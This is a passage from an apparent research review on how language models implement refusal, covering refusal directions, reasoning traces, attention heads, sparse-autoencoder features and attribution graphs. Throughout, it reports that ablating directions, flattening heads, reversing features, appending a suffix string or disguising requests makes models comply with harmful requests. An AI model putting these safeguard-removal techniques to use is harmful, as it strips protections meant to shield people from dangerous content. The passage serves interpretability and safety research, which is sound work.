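| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | No | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | No | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | Certainly | Shifts towards "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | Certainly | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The opposite effects are good evidence that the directions do different things. The refusal direction could still contain some information about harm, because it could strengthen both the judgement of harm and the tendency to say "No", with the second effect dominating. But the direction from the last template token seems unlikely to mainly represent harm.

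That conclusion may not apply to every vector Arditi and colleagues chose. Their vector for Llama-3 8B came from the first template token after the request and could combine both signals.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varied more with the kind of harm than the refusal direction did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.60 with those for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. The low similarities between some categories in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* do not contradict this, because they mostly involve requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Similarities among hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice ranged from 0.73 to 0.92.

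This separation weakens both accounts. A single refusal direction does not describe the whole process if the model first represents harm along another one. The band account is weaker because the gap Li and colleagues found at the last template token may show the model preparing to refuse rather than recognising harm. The band's location is less affected, since the most effective layers for both directions in Llama-3 fall inside layers 6 to 12. This agreement is only suggestive, because Zhao and colleagues did not study the role of individual layers.

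### Models that reason before answering

An ordinary chat model answers immediately after the prompt, but a reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, intermediate text that can affect whether it refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026) studied four open models. They generated five traces for each of 2,446 prompts and five answers from each trace, then scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. The table shows how much the scores varied.

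| Model | Average standard deviation, prompt fixed | Average standard deviation, prompt and trace fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

These averages exaggerate the influence of the trace. If one of 25 answers scores 1 and the others 0, the standard deviation is 0.196 across all answers but averages 0.08 within the five traces. This 59% drop would occur even if the trace had no influence. Individual prompts provide better evidence. For one harmful request to the DeepSeek Llama model, all ten answers from each of two traces complied fully, while all ten from each of three other traces refused.

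Yamaguchi and colleagues then selected prompts with this kind of split and regenerated the rest of the trace from successive points. In the DeepSeek Llama model, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence. A trace that described the request as someone else's question led to refusal, while one that treated it as a problem to work out usually led to compliance. The same opening sentences had broadly similar effects in the DeepSeek Qwen model, perhaps because both models were trained on text written by the same larger model. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome usually became clear more gradually.

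The researchers also computed refusal directions from two sets of tokens. For the prompt direction, they used the template tokens before the trace and compared prompts that mostly led to refusal with prompts that mostly led to compliance. For the trace direction, they averaged the activations over all the tokens in a trace and compared traces whose five answers were all refusals with traces whose five answers were all compliant.

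The prompt direction can only reflect what the model represents before it starts to reason. The trace direction can also reflect decisions the model makes later. The same prompt can supply both refusing and complying traces, which helps control for topic. However, a trace may include an explicit statement that the model must refuse, so a direction averaged over the trace's tokens could represent the meaning of that text instead of the process that led to it.

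Removing refusal directions increased compliance with harmful requests in all four models, but less reliably than in the ordinary chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested. It also typically reduced scores on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30% of their original values, so a single direction is harder to separate from general ability in these models. Method may contribute to this difference, because Yamaguchi and colleagues compared refused and answered requests within a harmful or borderline set, instead of comparing harmful requests with harmless ones.

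Both accounts rely mainly on activations at the end of the prompt, so both are less complete if refusal is determined later. The direction account is weakened more, because removing one direction also worked less well. The band account is about layer depth, and the same middle layers process every token of the trace, so they could still detect harm there. However, Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test whether refusal depends on particular layers.

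### A sufficient control and a fuller representation

The best defence of the direction account is that a vector can control refusal without representing every reason for it. A model might recognise several kinds of harm, as well as missing information and limits on its own abilities, then combine them into a common tendency to refuse. Strengthening that tendency would cause a refusal whatever the original reason. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* defends a version of this view, in which shared features control whether the model refuses and more specialised ones affect how it explains the refusal.

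This fits the modest reading of Arditi and colleagues' work as an existence proof. Adding one vector can still cause refusal, but the new experiments make that finding less distinctive, since category directions, optimised directions and sometimes a harmfulness direction can do the same. Evidence from removing directions is more informative, and it supports the narrower claim that one direction is often necessary for an ordinary chat model to refuse a plainly harmful request.

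An experiment could test whether the different signals act through a common direction. Researchers would remove one of the independent directions, then restore the normal projection onto the proposed common direction at a later layer. If refusal returned for every kind of request, the removed direction would affect refusal mainly through the common one. If it returned for only some kinds, refusal of the other kinds would depend on a separate mechanism.

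## Tracing the components that produce the refusal signal

Whether refusal depends on one direction or several, particular attention heads and feed-forward blocks must write each signal to the residual stream, and later components must read it. If the components that write the signal are concentrated in the middle layers, they would explain the band that Li and colleagues found. If they are spread from the first layers to the last, no band produces the refusal direction. Researchers have traced such components in several models, but they mostly studied what the components respond to rather than which layers they are in.

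### Scoring components by projection

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head has its own weights for drawing on earlier tokens, and each adds its own output to the stream. Because the stream is a sum, its projection onto the refusal direction is a sum too:

$$\hat{r} \cdot x = \hat{r} \cdot x^{(0)} + \sum_{c} \hat{r} \cdot o_c$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the token's embedding and $o_c$ is the output of component $c$, which is either a head or a feed-forward block. Direct attribution computes the term $\hat{r} \cdot o_c$ for every component and ranks the results. Suppose that $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$, the embedding contributes nothing, and only four components respond to a harmful request:

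| Component | Output | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Head A, layer 3 | (4, −3) | 0 |
| Head B, layer 7 | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Feed-forward block, layer 8 | (1, 3) | 3 |
| Head C, layer 9 | (1, −2) | −1 |

The contributions add up to 4. The feed-forward block contributes the most, and head C reduces the refusal signal. Head A has the longest output vector of the four, but it contributes zero because its output is orthogonal to the refusal direction.

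Arditi and colleagues applied this method to Qwen 1.8B Chat, using 128 harmful instructions that the model refuses. The eight heads that contributed most at the last token attended mainly to the user's instruction, so they appear to carry information about the request to the end of the prompt. But the measurement treats the instruction as one region and therefore cannot show whether the heads single out its harmful words.

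As a check, the researchers appended a string of text that makes the model answer, and compared its effect with that of random strings of the same length. The first string sharply reduced the eight heads' contributions and drew their attention away from the instruction. This links the heads' attention to the refusal signal, but the researchers changed the prompt and not the heads themselves. They also tested only one such string on one small model, and did not address whether the leading heads cluster at a particular depth.

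### What direct attribution misses

A component can matter without writing to the refusal direction. Suppose head A writes a signal that the request is harmful, and the block in layer 8 writes its 3 only when it reads that signal. Removing head A then lowers the total from 4 to 1. If the threshold for refusal is 1.5, removing head A stops the model from refusing, even though head A scored zero. The model still refuses when head B is removed, because the total is still 2.

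Direct attribution can also overstate a component's importance. As McGrath and colleagues found for factual recall, later components may make up for a missing one, so removing a high-scoring head might change little.

The ranking also depends on the chosen direction. With $(1, 0)$ in place of $(0.6, 0.8)$, the four contributions become 4, 2, 1 and 1. Head A moves to the top and the feed-forward block falls to joint last, although no component's output has changed. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, which is higher than the similarity between many of the refusal directions in the previous section.

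### Removing attention heads one at a time

Removing an attention head and measuring the change in the model's output captures indirect effects and requires no refusal direction. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), who also ran the early-layer probes, used this method in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. They tested Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, separate fine-tunes of the same base model. Each has 1,024 heads, with 32 in each of its 32 layers. They scored each head by how much its removal changed the final activations on a set of harmful requests, then generated replies to see whether removing the top-scoring heads reduced refusal.

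Most attention heads had a negligible effect on refusal. In Llama-2, the most important was head 26 of layer 2, four layers before the first of Li and colleagues' safety layers.

The result depends heavily on how a head is removed. One method makes the head attend equally to all tokens up to the current position. The other scales the head's output to almost zero. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of harmful requests answered after removing one top-ranked head.

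| Model | Requests | Attention flattened | Output near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Malicious Instruct | +63 | +1 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | JailbreakBench | +58 | −1 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | Malicious Instruct | +13 | +11 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | JailbreakBench | +24 | +16 |

The two methods also ranked different heads highly in Llama-2, with little overlap between their top tens. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the important heads extract information about harm, which they cannot do when their attention is flattened. But silencing a head removes that information too. Flattening also makes the head output an unusual mixture of tokens, which may disrupt later layers. If a head normally contributes 1 to a refusal signal of 6, silencing it leaves 5, but if the mixture contributes −3 instead, the signal falls to 2. The large effect would then come from the mixture rather than the loss of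 the head's normal contribution.

Zhou and colleagues suggest another explanation, that other components can compensate for a silenced head. One of their results supports this. When they chose heads separately for each request and scaled their outputs to near zero, silencing one head added only 7 and 3 points on the two sets of requests, while silencing three added 32 and 41. Replacing a head's output with its average over harmless requests would help distinguish between the two explanations.

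General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the effect of flattening, because scores on five ordinary tasks fell only slightly and the scoring counted very short or repetitive replies as safe. The effect was smaller in more realistic conditions than in the main tests, which used a plain query-and-answer frame. With Llama-2's official template and a short system prompt, flattening raised the share of harmful requests answered from zero to somewhat over 30%.

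Zhou and colleagues also copied the base model's attention weights into the aligned model, which still refused nearly as well. The heads therefore seem to acquire much of their function during pretraining, and alignment must have changed refusal mainly through other weights. This agrees with Zong and colleagues' transplants, in which feed-forward blocks restored more refusals than attention blocks did.

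A few scattered heads explain these results better than a contiguous band of layers does, but the results do not show that head 26 of layer 2 writes the refusal direction. It could instead supply information that the middle layers need, like layer 3 in case E. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) uses the refusal direction to select heads for removal and also finds that safety depends on a small number of them. It describes a training method that spreads safety over more heads, so the number of heads that write the refusal direction may depend on training.

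### Separate features for harm and refusal

Heads and feed-forward blocks usually serve many purposes at once, so other researchers have looked for more specific units, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Each feature has its own vector in a large dictionary, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it most.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer they took the ten features most similar to the refusal direction. They then used gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the choice between the token "I" and the first token of a willing answer, and kept the top 20 across all layers.

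Yeo and colleagues repeated this for seven categories of harm. They treated the features that appeared in every category, seven in Gemma and ten in Llama, as refusal features and the rest as harm features. To test this division, they multiplied the features' activations by a negative number. Doing this to the refusal features produced more harmful replies than doing it to the harm features, even within the harm features' own category.

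They then tested whether the harm features drive the refusal features. They multiplied the harm features' activations by −3 and measured the refusal features on the template tokens at the end of the prompt, where these features are strongest. As a control, they used a random set of features 100 times as large.

| Model | Fall in refusal features, harm features reversed | Fall in refusal features, random set | Fall in probability of "I", harm features reversed | Fall in probability of "I", random set |
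|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48% | 5% | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 19% | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The harm features clearly have a causal effect on refusal, although the control may be weaker than its size suggests. Most features are inactive on any given prompt, so multiplying them by −3 changes nothing. A stricter control would use only features active on the same request. Multiplying by a negative number also pushes active features outside their normal range, so the test is stronger evidence that they can influence refusal than of how much they normally contribute.

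A comparison of prompts supports the same order of events without changing any activation. Yeo and colleagues paired disguised harmful requests, which the models had answered, with plain versions that they refused. In Llama, the disguise weakened the refusal features by 40% but the harm features by only 10%, so the model still represented much of the harm but did not refuse. In Gemma, the refusal features fell by 73% and the harm features by 49%, so the disguise also affected the earlier step of representing harm.

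*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) describes a cleaner intervention on the instruction-tuned versions of the same two models, which sets selected features to zero instead of reversing them. The search starts with features close to a refusal direction and prunes them to a minimal set whose removal turns a refusal into an answer. The researchers also found redundancy among the features, so a feature may contribute to refusal even if removing it alone has no effect.

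Both searches start near the refusal direction and could miss features that influence it from elsewhere. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for such features in Gemma-2-2b-it with gradients. They measured the refusal signal as the projection of the last token's activation after layer 15, and calculated how it would respond to small changes at layer 5:

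$$g_i = \nabla_{x_i^{(5)}} \big(\hat{r} \cdot x_{\text{last}}^{(15)}\big), \qquad s_j = \sum_i d_j \cdot g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient at prompt token $i$, $d_j$ is the vector of feature $j$, and a high score $s_j$ means adding the feature should strengthen the refusal signal. The method detects indirect effects because the gradient includes every path from layer 5 to layer 15. But the gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and Lee, Breck and Arditi expect the method to work poorly on requests the model already refuses, where the signal may have reached its maximum.

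They therefore used three harmless requests that the model came close to refusing. For a question about testing new bacteria in a laboratory, the high-scoring features included one for infectious disease. Adding it to the prompt tokens made the model refuse and warn about a dangerous pathogen. For a question about receiving payment from a client, adding a feature for scams made the model say it would not help with a scam. One reader objected that models may decide to refuse first and invent a reason afterwards, which would make the wording of a refusal weak evidence of its cause. A request about hugging provides better evidence, because its top features raised the refusal signal at layer 15 much more than random features did.

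### Tracing a request through Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced connections between features through all of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a 30-million-feature replacement for its feed-forward blocks, kept the original attention patterns fixed, and added error terms for what the features failed to reproduce. For a given prompt, they could then work backwards from an output token to the features that raised its score. They call the resulting diagram an attribution graph.

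One prompt from Lindsey and colleagues asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude will advertise either product alone but refuses to advertise the combination, which produces a toxic gas, so it has to infer the harm from the two products together. Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from the "I" that opens "I apologize". They tested the graph by ablating its key features in the original model and found that this could prevent the refusal.

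In the graph for a direct question about making a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Those features and the word "make" activate features for making a bomb, then features for dangerous weapon requests, and then general features for harmful requests and refusals. The general features raise the score of "I".

Lindsey and colleagues found the same order when they estimated connections that hold across prompts. Features for particular harms, such as backdoors in hacking, fed into features that respond to many kinds of harmful request, usually in a conversation with an assistant. Across 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features were consistently influential, and they fell into several loose groups. This suggests that the mechanism is more complex than a single yes-or-no classifier.

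Another experiment tested whether specific features activate general ones. The model had spelled out the word "BOMB" in reply to a disguised request, without refusing. Strengthening a feature for making a bomb at that word activated the harmful-request features and could make the model refuse immediately. Strengthening early features for the word "bomb" raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most. Refusal evidently depends on the model recognising the request for instructions, not just the dangerous word.

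Lindsey and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model about many separate harms and that fine-tuning then connects them to general features for harmful requests. In support, they note that feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. But such text contains few refusals, so a dictionary trained on it may lack refusal features even if the model has them. Yeo and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on Gemma's base model still reproduced the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.98 after further training on chat data.

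Attribution graphs also miss some mechanisms because they treat attention patterns as fixed. In another test on the disguised request, Lindsey and colleagues switched off features for the start of a new sentence. These features had seemed to help the model turn from answering to refusing. With them off, the model mostly refused directly if its attention patterns were frozen, but went on answering if the patterns could change. The features evidently worked mainly by changing which tokens the model attended to.

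The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can explain a refusal. Features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names normally suppress them. When a user asks about an unknown person, the familiar-name features stay inactive and the model refuses. Lindsey and colleagues found this mechanism only by comparing such a prompt with one about Michael Jordan. They report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the published cases as examples of mechanisms that exist, not as a representative sample.

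### Where the writers lie

Yeo and colleagues' study offers the most support for a band. The features they selected in Gemma-2-2B were most common in layers 12 to 16 of 26, within the middle third of the network. Li and colleagues' band for the older Gemma-2b-it, layers 6 to 11 of 18, is also the middle third. Yeo and colleagues' example features for Llama-3.1-8B come from layers 10 and 11, within the band that Li and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B.

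This agreement is weaker evidence about which components write the refusal signal than it seems. Yeo and colleagues chose candidate features by their similarity to a direction from layer 15 in Gemma and layer 11 in Llama, which favours features near those layers. Their autoencoders also read the residual stream, which still contains everything that earlier layers wrote, so a feature found at layer 14 may come from layer 8. Autoencoders trained on the separate outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks would show where a feature enters the stream.

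The other feature studies establish the order in which features act, but not the range of layers involved. Lee, Breck and Arditi's features at layer 5 influence a signal at layer 15, so the layers in between could turn specific concepts into a refusal signal, much as Li and colleagues propose. However, Lee, Breck and Arditi chose layer 5 arbitrarily and analysed no other layer. Lindsey and colleagues describe specific features as upstream of general ones but don't assign either group to a range of layers.

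Direct attribution could answer the question in Llama-3 8B, where both a band and a refusal direction are available. Six of the twelve layers that write before the direction's source layer are in the band, so the band would supply half of the projection at that point if every layer contributed equally. A share close to 100% would support the band account. Measuring the projection after the last layer would also include later layers, and the band's seven layers would then supply only 22% if every layer contributed equally.

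### From the signal to the first word

Researchers know less about the components that read the refusal signal than about those that produce it. Lee, Breck and Arditi describe refusal as three stages: early layers assess the request, middle layers write the refusal direction, and later layers turn it into words, a stage they regard as poorly understood. Researchers could look for the components that read the signal by changing the projection onto the refusal direction at a middle layer and measuring which later components change their output.

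*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines what may be the end of this process. The researchers used a dictionary of 32,768 features to decompose a refusal direction taken after block 27 of a small model. Several features made up the direction, but only one promoted the opening token "As", and that token carried the direction's causal effect. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers from their search to try to avoid this kind of result. The direction came from comparing refusals with wrong answers rather than harmful requests with harmless ones, so refusals of harmful requests may work differently.

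The choice of token position can also favour components that read the refusal signal over those that produce it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* applies its autoencoder analysis only at the position where the model commits to a response, to avoid features that react to the input. The features it found in every category may therefore belong to a shared final stage, even if different components detect the different reasons for refusing.
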